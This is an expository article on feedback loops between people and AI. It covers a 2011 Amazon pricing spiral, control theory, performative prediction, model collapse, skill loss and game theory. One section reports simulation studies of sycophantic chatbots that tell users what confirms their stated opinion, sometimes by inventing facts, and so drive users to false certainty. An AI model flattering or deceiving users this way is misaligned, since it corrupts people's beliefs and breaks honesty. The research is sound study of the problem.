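# Feedback between people and AI systems, and the collective outcomes that no party controls

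## How two parties can produce a result that neither chose

People and AI systems respond to one another repeatedly. A shopper haggles with a sales bot. A news app ranks stories, and its makers retrain it on the clicks. After enough rounds, these exchanges can produce a result that nobody involved chose and that nobody could have predicted from one participant's behaviour. Control engineers, economists, sociologists and psychologists have studied such results for decades, often under different names. A small case from 2011, involving two booksellers and two programs far simpler than current AI systems, introduces most of their vocabulary.

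### A price spiral on Amazon

In April 2011, a researcher in a biology laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers also offered new copies, one for $1,730,045.91 and the other, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, for $2,198,177.95. Michael Eisen, the head of the laboratory, writes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) that he first thought the prices were a joke. But both sellers seemed legitimate, and the prices looked random enough to suggest that a computer had set them. When both prices rose the next day, he began to track them and worked out the pattern from the listed prices alone.

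Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, prices double in just under three rounds. Ten rounds multiply them by about 10.78, raising a price of $2.2 million to $23.7 million. Before rounding, the result is within a hundred dollars of the peak that Eisen saw on 18 April, $23,698,655.93 (plus $3.99 shipping).

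Nobody knows when the price began to rise. If each program changed its price once a day, a copy priced at $100 would have taken about six weeks to reach $2.2 million, so the programs may have run unwatched for some time.

The sellers' motives are also guesswork. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted its price to be slightly the lowest. He suspected that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and set its price high enough to buy the book elsewhere if an order came in. Neither the sellers nor Amazon answered reporters' questions, according to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011). The evidence for the two multipliers is much stronger than the evidence for the motives, because the same ratios recurred for a week.

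Each rule is sensible enough against a rival who sets prices by hand. The table pairs each rule with the other, with a copy of itself, and with a seller who always charges $40.

| One seller's price | Other seller's price | Factor per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 × rival | 1.270589 × rival | 1.268 | Both prices rise 27% a round |
| 0.9983 × rival | 0.9983 × rival | 0.997 | Both fall about a third of a percent a round |
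| 1.270589 × rival | 1.270589 × rival | 1.614 | Both rise 61% a round |
| 0.9983 × rival | Fixed at $40 | None | $39.93 and $40, for good |
| 1.270589 × rival | Fixed at $40 | None | $50.82 and $40, for good |

So neither rule alone would make prices keep rising. Undercutting pushes prices down, and charging 27% more than a fixed price gives a price that is also fixed.

### The vocabulary

A *response rule* specifies what a party does given what it has seen of the others. Examples include "charge 0.9983 times the rival's price" and a driver's habit of braking when the car ahead brakes. Response rules can be programmed, learned, or set by human custom.

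When A's behaviour changes B's and B's then changes A's, the two form a *feedback loop*. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, a standard engineering textbook, warn that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning becomes circular here because each system drives the other, so the two have to be analysed as a whole. They call two systems joined in a cycle a *closed loop*. If one of the links is cut, the loop is *open*, as in the two rows of the table where one seller never looks at the other.

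Most loops do not explode. Åström and Murray give the example of blood sugar: the pancreas releases insulin when glucose rises and glucagon when it falls, and the level stays near 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres. What separates the pancreas from the booksellers is mainly the *loop gain*, the factor by which one full trip round the loop multiplies a small change. With a gain of 0.5, a disturbance of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. With the booksellers' 1.268 it grows without limit. (Delay matters as well, since a late correction can make a loop swing back and forth.)

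The growth rate of the fly book's price is a *joint outcome* because it depends on both sellers' response rules, and nobody can work it out from either rule alone. It is also a *collective outcome*, a property of the pair or the market as a whole, like the split of traffic between two roads or a belief that a group comes to share.

A situation has *strategic interdependence* when each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. A bookseller who asks $49 for a book will probably win the sale if a rival asks $50 for the same book, but will lose it if the rival asks $30. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes in its definition of the field the possibility that no player intended the outcome.

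The field's central concept is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone driving on the right is an example, because a driver who switches to the left on her own only gets hurt. Another encyclopedia article, *Game Theory*, defines the condition in terms of beliefs, with each player doing the best thing given what they expect of the others, and those expectations being correct. The fly book's prices were never close to an equilibrium. At $23.7 million, a seller with a copy on the shelf could have gained by cutting the price to something a biologist might pay. An outcome that nobody chose can thus be an equilibrium, where no party can do better by changing course alone, or a runaway process in which no one is choosing anything.

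*Decentralised coordination* is order that arises from separate choices without a planner or an agreement. In an odd example, the booksellers kept their prices in fixed proportion for days with no contact between them. *Human-machine social systems*, a review by Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), describes a more useful form on Wikipedia. When the anti-vandalism program ClueBot NG went down, other bots, editors with semi-automatic tools and people using ordinary browsers still caught up with the vandalism, though more slowly.

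### What it means that neither party controls the outcome

"Control" can mean several things, and psychologists have quantified some of them. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* applies Harold Kelley and John Thibaut's interdependence theory to a game in which two players each pick X or Y. If both pick X they get 60 each, and if both pick Y they get 40 each. When they differ, the one who picked Y gets 80 and the other gets 20. A player who switches from X to Y raises their own payoff by 20, whatever the other does. This is the player's reflexive control. The same switch lowers the other player's payoff by 40, which is the player's fate control. Each player's choice therefore affects the other's payoff twice as much as their own. Since each does better individually by picking Y, they end up with 40 each, a Nash equilibrium, even though both would get 60 if they both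 picked X.

Suppose two drivers approach each other and each chooses to keep left or keep right. Both score 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise. If the other driver is equally likely to choose either side, neither driver's choice changes anyone's average score. The score depends entirely on whether the two choices match, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the safety each driver contributed.

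The test for the booksellers is to change one pricing rule while keeping the other. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, prices would have drifted down if bordeebook's had been below about 1.0017. With bordeebook's at 1.270589, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21% to get the same effect. Either seller could therefore have changed the result by adopting another rule. But neither determined the outcome alone, in that the size of the change it needed depended on its rival's rule, and no multiplier guarantees stable prices against every rival.

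Either of them could have stopped it at any time, though. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, the sociologist James Coleman (1968) treated a voting member's power to initiate action and power to prevent it as separate quantities. Leech (2002) sets out the arithmetic in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*. For a committee of two that acts only if both agree, there are four possible combinations of votes, and one leads to action. In that case either member can block by switching to no, so each has a power to prevent of 1, the maximum. In only one of the three cases without action could a given member bring it about by switching to yes, so each has a power to initiate of 1/3. Leech points out that a full veto does not make a member a dictator, and mentions the United States, which has a guaranteed veto over certain important decisions in the International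 Monetary Fund.

The price spiral could continue only while both programs kept running, so each seller, like each member of that committee, could veto it. But a veto only stops the current process, and what happens next still depends on the other party.

On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. Profnath briefly set the level of both prices, because it had departed from its own rule while bordeebook's kept running. It could not set the gap between them, and it would have kept control only as long as bordeebook left its program alone. The manual cut did not solve the problem, and the price climbed again. Anderson, in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found it at $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN reported $976.98 on the following Monday. The first figure is too low, and the later rise too fast, for one round a day at the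 old multipliers, so somebody may have changed the timing or the rules.

A change to the pricing rule would have stopped the prices from climbing. Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sold pricing software to Amazon merchants, told CNN that sellers can set a maximum and a minimum for the prices the program sets. If profnath's program had never gone above $100, bordeebook's price would have stopped at about $127.

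### One-way influence and simple sums

Many simpler processes can be mistaken for feedback, including influence that runs in only one direction. *The Making of a Fly* has influenced many biologists, but none of them has changed its text. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) illustrates the distinction for AI with two examples. A chatbot that stores nothing can give an answer that changes what a person does, but the person's reaction does not affect how the model behaves later. A news recommender called DRN does have feedback, because it picks a list of stories, records what the reader clicks and whether the reader returns, and updates its policy before it picks again.

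The chatbot example holds for a single answer. In a longer conversation, even a model with no lasting memory receives the earlier messages as input, so the user's response to one reply helps shape the next. This is a feedback loop by the definition used here, and it ends when the conversation does. Whether a system counts as one side of a loop can therefore depend on the period considered.

The other simpler case is an outcome that is just a sum or average of individual contributions. Suppose a hundred people guess the weight of an ox without talking to each other, and someone takes the average. If one person raises their guess by 100 kilograms, the average goes up by one kilogram whatever the other ninety-nine guessed, so each person's contribution can be separated from the rest. Tsvetkova and colleagues stress that collective outcomes in mixed groups of people and machines can be fundamentally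 different from a sum or average.

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives one way to express the difference as a formula. The quality of what a person and an AI produce together is the person's own quality, plus the AI's, plus the product of the two multiplied by a coefficient α. When α is zero, the joint quality is just the sum, and when α is positive, the pair does better than their separate results would suggest. The paper presents the formula as an idealisation and recommends comparing the pair with each member working alone. That comparison is safer because real scores have a maximum and rarely follow such a simple formula.

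An interaction term can arise without a feedback loop, as when a person edits a machine's draft once and the result is better than either could manage alone. *Socioduality* (2026) sets a stricter condition for calling something interaction. Besides listing what the human and the AI each produced, an analyst has to show that one party's response became part of the conditions under which the other made its next move. The booksellers meet that condition. The word "sum" needs care in their case, because on a logarithmic scale their growth rate is the sum of about −0.002 a round from profnath and +0.239 from bordeebook. A tally of the sellers taken separately would still miss the compounding, because if profnath had not been following, bordeebook's +0.239 would have raised the price only once.

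### Three ways that machines change a group

The two programs on Amazon interacted only with each other until a person stepped in. Most cases of current interest involve both people and machines, including AI agents, which are systems that repeatedly choose actions on someone's behalf. AI agents now set prices too. Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish three orders of difference between these mixed groups and groups made up only of people.

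First-order differences come from machines acting differently from people. They would appear even if nobody knew the machines were there and every human behaved as before. For example, high-frequency trading programs tend to react similarly to the same public news, so their trades are more correlated than those of human traders. A market with many of these programs can therefore be more prone to cascades.

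Groups that include both people and machines differ from human groups partly because of how their members interact. People treat machines differently from other people. For example, they cooperate less when they know that their partner is a bot. Machines also interact with each other. On Wikipedia, bots repeatedly undo each other's edits over long periods, though mostly as routine maintenance.

Third-order differences arise indirectly, when the presence of machines changes behaviour elsewhere in the group. People can act differently merely because they suspect that some participants are bots. In some market experiments, the presence of trading algorithms led human traders to behave more rationally, which reduced price bubbles. In small teams, a robot that expressed vulnerability made the human members more willing to admit mistakes and console one another.

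The scheme helps show what a given study leaves out. Comparing one bot with one person, each tested alone, can reveal how their response rules differ, but this covers only the first order. An experiment that hides its bots removes most of what people do because they know or suspect a machine is present. To see all three orders, a study would ideally compare human-only, mixed and machine-only groups, with the bots declared in some and covert in others. Tsvetkova and colleagues call for roughly this design. Their own review is a narrative survey of selected examples, most of them fairly simple bots, and does not estimate how large each order of difference usually is.

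### Kinds of evidence

Eisen could work out both response rules from outside because each was a single constant. People and programs that learn don't respond by a fixed constant, so researchers have to study the feedback loop with other methods. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) compares the main methods for recommender systems, and its assessment applies to most of the field.

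Mathematical models and simulations let researchers change one parameter at a time and rerun the same history. One simulation that Pedreschi and colleagues describe sent police officers each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime and fed the crimes they discovered back into the prediction. The officers kept returning to the same districts, and the simulated crime map drifted away from the historical record. This shows that such a loop can distort a crime map, but not that it has done so in any city, because the outcome follows from the researchers' assumptions.

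Controlled experiments are the best way to show cause. Twitter gave some users a personalised timeline and others a chronological one, so it could attribute the difference in political content to the personalisation. But the results of an experiment hold only for the people and conditions it includes, and experiments seldom run long enough, or leave the system free enough, for both sides to adapt. Observational data from real platforms cover far more people over longer periods, but cause is harder to establish because people who click on extreme videos may have been looking for them already. Chat logs and accident reports show the sequence of moves in detail, though usually for cases that went wrong badly enough for someone to look. The fly book's price spiral is one such case. Eisen thought it impossible that his laboratory had stumbled on the only one, and he was probably right, but a single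 case doesn't show how many pairs of pricing programs settled at sensible prices.

The most important gap for studying feedback is in the data. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, the available data typically include what users chose at one moment but not the recommendations they had just seen, and outsiders do not know how often a platform retrains its system on those choices. To trace the influence in both directions, researchers would need to know, for every round, what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how the system changed as a result. The platforms own most of that data and rarely publish it.

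## Mathematical models of two parties adjusting to each other

Such round-by-round records are scarce, so much of what researchers know about feedback in general comes from equations and simulations in which they set the rules for how each party responds to the other.

### Growth, decay and oscillation

Suppose that two parties, A and B, have settled into a routine, and A then departs from it by a small amount x. B reacts with a change of bx, and A reacts to that with a change of abx. Each round multiplies the departure by ab, the loop gain, so after n rounds the departure is (ab)ⁿx.

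A loop in which every reaction is proportional to its cause is *linear*. Disturbances decay if the gain is between −1 and 1, and grow if it is outside that range. A negative gain makes the pair oscillate, because each round reverses the direction of the disturbance. With a gain of −0.5, a disturbance of 8 becomes −4, then 2, then −1. With a gain of −1.5, it becomes −12, then 18, then −27.

Whether a change dies out or grows depends only on the gain, which is the product of the two parties' responses. If one party triples every change and its partner passes on a fifth of the result, the gain is 0.6 and the change dies out. If the partner passes on half, the gain is 1.5 and the change grows.

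Real response rules are seldom straight lines, but most smooth curves are nearly straight close to a resting point, so the gain there usually determines whether a small disturbance dies out. The gain does not determine where a growing disturbance ends up, because the disturbance may reach a limit, such as a price cap or 100% confidence.

### Acting on old information

Delay can destabilise a loop that would otherwise settle. Suppose a navigation app redirects cars to keep two roads equally fast. An accident makes the main road 8 minutes slower, and the app overcorrects by 1.5 times the difference. This 12-minute shift leaves the main road 4 minutes faster. The next correction leaves it 2 minutes slower, and the one after that 1 minute faster. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the error shrinks towards zero. With current data, the loop settles if each correction is less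 than twice the error.

Now suppose the app's traffic data are one step old. The table shows how many minutes slower the main road is, with negative numbers where it is faster.

| Correction and data | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × error, current | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| 1.5 × error, one step old | 8 | 8 | −4 | −16 | −10 | 14 | 29 | 8 |
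| 1 × error, one step old | 8 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 × error, one step old | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

With old data, the app corrects the same problem twice. By step 2, its first correction has already made the main road faster, but the data still show an 8-minute delay, so the app sends even more cars to the other route.

If e(t) is the error at step t and k is the size of the correction, a loop that uses data one step old obeys e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1). Substituting e(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0. When k is above 1/4, the two solutions for z are complex numbers of size √k, so the error swings back and forth, and the swings change by a factor of √k at each step. The exact limit is therefore k = 1, below which the swings die out and above which they grow. At k = 1.5 they grow by about 22% a step. With data two steps old, the limit falls further, to about 0.62.

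Pilots can get into the same trouble when an aircraft responds late to the controls. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, are also slow by the standards of machinery. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) treat a model's response time as a delay in a control loop, because its answer is based on measurements taken before it began to generate. They treat a failed call to the model as a lost message, which leaves the old settings in force. They advise letting the language model change goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the machine stable at millisecond rates. Even then, the argument for stability holds only if the language model's errors are bounded. They describe their stability condition as a design template rather than a theorem, and consider the shortage of formal proofs the field's main open problem.

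### Forecasts that change what they forecast

If enough drivers follow the navigation app's forecast that a road will be fast, it won't be. Similarly, a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical theory of such cases. It assumes that using a model with parameters θ produces a particular distribution of data, D(θ). The developer trains a new model on those data, puts it into use, collects the resulting data, and trains again.

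In a one-variable example, an island holds an annual festival that would attract 10,000 people without any publicity. Every two visitors forecast attract one more, because hotels and bands prepare for a crowd. A forecast of 10,000 therefore brings 15,000 people. If the organisers use each year's attendance as their next forecast, they will forecast 15,000, then 17,500, then 18,750, and approach 20,000, where the forecast equals attendance.

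That forecast is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best forecast for the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data its own use would produce. Let L(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data D, and let D(θ) be the data that using θ produces. A stable model θₛ minimises L(θ, D(θₛ)), with the data held fixed, while an optimal model minimises L(θ, D(θ)), where the data change with the model.

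For the festival, the stable and optimal models coincide, at least if attendance varies randomly by the same amount whatever the forecast. They differ when a forecast also affects how predictable the outcome is. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin and a feature X that is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so ε is how strongly the forecast moves the true probability in its own direction. If the developer uses squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

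With μ at 0.1 and ε at 0.3, the stable model forecasts a 64.3% chance of heads when X is +1, and heads comes up 64.3% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 75%, but heads comes up only 67.5% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower (0.225 against 0.230), because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A developer who cares only about this error has a reason to influence people's behavior as well as predict it.

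Ordinary retraining heads for the stable point, if it settles at all. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does so when

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data's distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and a larger γ means that the error rises more sharply away from the best model. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of that function can change as the model or the data change. The proof shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. This factor is an upper bound on the loop gain, and the condition keeps it below 1.

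For the festival, if the loss is half the squared error, γ and β both equal 1, so the condition is ε < 1. With ε at 0.5, the forecast settles. If each forecast visitor attracted 1.2 more, the forecasts would go from 10,000 to 22,000 to 36,400 and keep rising until the island was full.

Each part of the condition is necessary. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which the error function has no curvature and retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond. In another example, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 and no stable forecast exists. When the error function is sharply curved and the data respond only weakly, every stable model is close to every optimal one. This is useful because anyone can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once, while checking whether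 it is optimal requires knowing how the world would respond to every alternative.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compares the convergence theorem with the GMS theorem, a 1950s result on when a published forecast can still come true. The convergence theorem also gives a procedure for finding such a forecast.

However, it makes the strong assumptions that the distribution D(θ) depends only on the latest model and that people finish adapting before the developer collects new data. These may be reasonable for traffic, where drivers adapt within hours, but loan applicants may need years to work out what a bank rewards. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys extensions in which the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model.

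Memory can change the result. Suppose that each additional visitor in a festival's forecast keeps 1.2 others away. If everyone reacts fully before the next forecast, the gain is −1.2 and the swings grow. If attendance moves only halfway to its new level each year, the gain is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the forecast settles almost at once. Adjusting gradually but without delay can stabilise a loop, while making the full correction on old information can destabilise it.

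Other extensions assume that people know less. The original theory lets the population react to a model's exact parameters, which a bank's customers never see. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data depend on the model's predictions instead. In a special case that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, predictions change only outcomes, as when a school gives extra help to pupils whom a model expects to drop out. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one settles in a wider class of problems, and often faster.

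Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had measured D(θ) directly, which would require a company to deploy many different models and wait for people to adapt to each. Experiments instead use invented populations, or real data with an invented reaction added. For instance, Perdomo and colleagues took a real credit dataset and assumed a formula for how applicants would alter their finances. Without such measurements, nobody knows how many deployed systems satisfy ε < γ/β. The theory also models only one developer, but when several retrain at once, each one's data depend on the others' models too.

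### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

A chatbot can influence its user within a single conversation, without any retraining. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether flattery could make even a perfectly logical person certain of something false. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether some claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and begins at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

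1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply is whatever will most strengthen the opinion that the user has just stated, even if the bot has to make it up.
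4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The parameter π is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. As a rough guide to real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 measurements of 50% to 70% across a range of leading models. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measured how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at some point.

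A user needs only 12 net confirming messages (confirmations minus contradictions) to go from 50% to 99% confidence. By Bayes' rule, each reply multiplies the user's odds by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5 in the direction it supports. Reaching 99% from 50% means raising the odds from 1:1 to 99:1. Eleven net confirming messages give odds of about 86:1, and twelve give about 130:1.

An impartial bot seldom leads the user to false certainty. Three in five of its replies point towards the truth, and the chance that these ever fall 12 behind the replies pointing the other way is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. Chandra and colleagues found a significantly higher rate of false certainty at every level of sycophancy they tested, even π = 0.1, and the rate rose with π to 50% at π = 1. At π = 1 the replies contain no information about the world, so the user becomes sure of whatever she happens to say most often early on,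 which is as likely to be true as false. The model's settings imply that her first stated opinion predicts her final one in about 74% of these conversations.

To separate the effect of flattery from that of false information, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made things up at random. This removes the feedback, because the user's opinion no longer affects the reply. Random invention caused some false certainty, but flattery caused significantly more at every level of π above 0. This is the paper's best evidence that feedback adds to the effect of bad information.

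They then tested two remedies. The first, restricting the bot to true statements, reduced false certainty but did not remove it, because a bot can flatter by choosing which truths to mention. When the user states the false view, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time, and a fully sycophantic bot will report a fact that does. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, the average message makes her more sure of it. By the same arithmetic, no more than about 15% of users would ever become 99% sure, well below the 50% for a bot that can invent facts.

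Warning the user worked better. The informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot picks its replies, and estimates both π and the truth during the conversation. Her rate of false certainty was significantly above the impartial baseline only when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. When flattery was more frequent, she detected it and stopped trusting the replies. Combining both remedies worked less well than the warning alone, as the truthful bot misled informed users more often than the inventive one did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to detect statistically.

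These effects on informed users are small, however. According to PPC Land, a trade news site for digital marketing, the scale on the graph for informed users stops at 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. The numbers are low because a Bayesian who starts at 50% and understands her source correctly can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most one time in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery that she considered equally likely. Chandra and colleagues reply that a small increase still affects many people when a billion use chatbots. They are right if the simulated rates apply to real conversations.

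That is doubtful because the model assumes that the user has no other source of information for 100 rounds and that a naive user never becomes suspicious. The result also depends heavily on what she believes at the start. With a bot that always flatters, a user who starts out 77% sure of the truth has about a 2.6% chance of becoming certain of the falsehood, while one who starts out 77% sure of the falsehood has about a 97% chance. The danger in this model is therefore concentrated among people who already lean towards a false idea, and the rate in any real population would depend on how many such people it contains.

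Even in the worst case that Chandra and colleagues simulated, half the users ended up certain of the truth. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* misreads this work when it describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed" regardless of the user's initial scepticism. A model like theirs can show that an outcome is possible and which link in the loop produces it, but not how often it occurs.

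Real people may not update like this either. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of 240 participants and 7,200 trials, found that reported beliefs often did not change at all after feedback. Some of that may come from people rounding their answers, but a user who ignores many replies would need a longer conversation to reach 99%.

Other models of flattery predict different final beliefs. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, assume that the bot draws its examples as though the user's hypothesis were true. They prove that each user then becomes more certain, while the average belief across users stays the same. If 30 people in 100 start with one idea and 70 with another, about 30 end up convinced of the first and 70 of the second, so the group as a whole has learned nothing. They also ran an online test in which 557 people tried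 to find the rule behind sets of three numbers. 5.9% of those with an unmodified chatbot found it, compared with 29.5% of those who received randomly chosen examples.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, model the conversation as a continuous process in which the user would drift back towards her usual view if left alone. The strength of the feedback is the product of two numbers: how strongly the bot echoes her and how much she enjoys flattery. For a user with no initial leaning, belief stays at 50% until that product exceeds 2r, where r is the rate at which she would switch between the two views unprompted. Above this threshold, 50% becomes unstable and two lasting beliefs appear, one on either side. These need not be extreme, since she settles at about 90% sure at twice the threshold and reaches 99% only at almost 11 times the threshold.

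In this model, strong outside evidence can also pull her back. Ghosh and colleagues represent an informed user as one whom flattery barely affects, so their model assumes that warnings work. Chandra and colleagues give their user the knowledge and calculate how much it helps her, which is a better test of a warning. Neither group measured its parameters in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) addresses the related problem of separating each party's influence on the other in chat logs.

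### Skill, reliance and training data

The models described so far cover one conversation or one forecasting system. Other models cover years, over which people may lose the skills for tasks they delegate to AI while developers train new AI systems on text written by people and older systems.

Some of this work builds on an earlier finding that when developers repeatedly train models on the output of previous models, the variety of that output shrinks, a process known as *model collapse*. Sampling alone can cause it. Suppose that an expression accounts for 1 in every 1,000 items of human writing, and each new model learns only from 1,000 items produced by the previous one. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the first sample does not include the expression. A model that copies the frequencies in that sample will never produce the expression, and neither will its successors. Real training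 sets are far larger, and real models don't copy frequencies exactly, but rare material is still the most likely to be lost. Adding fresh human writing in each round can bring the expression back, so the result depends on how much human text the synthetic text replaces.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, cite a 2024 study of model collapse by Shumailov and colleagues and combine the idea with the loss of human skill. They use three equations:

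- Human skill H: dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H
- Data quality Q: dQ/dt = cH − dA + r_Q
- Model capability M: dM/dt = eQ − fS + r_M

The left-hand sides are rates of change. The variable u is the share of thinking that people hand over to AI, and ranges from 0 to 1. A and S represent the harm from AI-generated material, and both grow in proportion to u times M. The r terms represent outside help, such as education, data curation and technical innovation. The other letters are positive constants.

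Wu and colleagues describe three regimes. In *co-evolutionary enhancement*, people rely little on the AI, and human skill, data quality and model capability rise together. In *fragile equilibrium*, moderate reliance and continued outside help keep all three steady. In *degenerative convergence*, heavy reliance makes skill and data quality fall, while model capability settles at a level with little diversity. They report that the system tips from enhancement into degeneration when u passes a critical value.

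The equations as printed do not produce that tipping point. For any fixed u above zero, they have exactly one resting point, which is always stable, and raising u lowers it smoothly. For example, with a and b both 1 and no outside help, human skill settles at (1 − u)/u, which is 3 when people hand over a quarter of their thinking, 1 at a half and 1/3 at three quarters. The three regimes therefore differ only in whether the system's resting point is above, near or below where it began.

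The loop from people to data to models also never returns to people, because with u fixed, model capability has no effect on human skill. If better models led people to rely on them more, the loop would close and a tipping point might exist. Wu and colleagues present their model as conceptual and do not fit it to data.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) does include this feedback loop, by letting people choose whether to work with AI. The benefit of unaided work is proportional to a person's skill. Practice raises skill towards a maximum of 1, and reliance on AI lowers it towards a floor. AI-assisted work brings a fixed benefit minus a penalty that grows as more people use AI, because their work becomes less original. People tend to copy whoever is doing better, and occasionally switch at random.

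In one example, unaided work at full skill yields 1, the AI benefit is 0.6, the penalty at full adoption is 0.25 and the skill floor is zero. If nobody uses AI, everyone is skilled and unaided work yields 1, compared with 0.6 for using AI. If everybody uses AI, unaided skill has vanished and unaided work yields nothing, while using AI still yields 0.35. Both situations are stable, so the population's history determines which one it is in.

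This dependence on history, known as *hysteresis*, makes adoption hard to reverse. As the AI benefit slowly rises, the population keeps working unaided until the benefit reaches about 0.925, then switches to AI. It switches back only if the benefit falls to about 0.325. Two stable states can exist only if the income lost to skill decay exceeds the originality penalty by a margin that depends on random switching. With the other settings unchanged, this requires AI users to eventually lose more than about 27% of their unaided skill. Frigerio and colleagues cite short experiments in which AI help reduced people's later unaided performance, but these do not establish a permanent loss of any size.

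The result changes again when the model tracks individuals, because people who still work unaided are more skilled than average and so have less reason to switch to AI than the average would suggest. If people rarely change their way of working, this difference in skill weakens the lock-in, but the population can split into skilled independent workers and others who depend on AI. More varied AI output reduces the originality penalty and can make widespread adoption harder to undo.

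Long-term models can oscillate as well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models two human abilities, reasoning in unfamiliar situations and accumulated knowledge, while AI alters how strongly each supports the other. If reasoning contributes too little to knowledge, the stable healthy state can disappear. If accumulated knowledge reduces reasoning instead of supporting it, the two can rise and fall in a lasting cycle. Jolakoski and colleagues treat irreversible decline as a hypothesis. One of the experiments they cite followed 54 adults for four months, which is too short to detect a change in abilities that develop over a lifetime.

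## Game theory and learning among many parties

The models of flattery and retraining mostly pair one party that learns with another that reacts by a fixed rule. When all the parties learn and have their own interests, economists usually start by looking for Nash equilibria. But many games have several equilibria, and players may never reach any of them.

### Many equilibria in one game

In the earlier X-or-Y game, each player gets 60 if both pick X and 40 if both pick Y. If they pick differently, the one who picks Y gets 80 and the other gets 20. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to pick Y.

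Repeating the game can add other equilibria. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that each player picks X until the other picks Y, then picks Y for good. If both players follow this rule, each gets 60 a round, for an expected total of 60/(1 − δ). A player who breaks it gets 80 once and 40 in every later round, for an expected total of 80 + 40δ/(1 − δ). Following the rule is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more, so cooperation is then an equilibrium. It is also still an equilibrium for both players to always pick Y.

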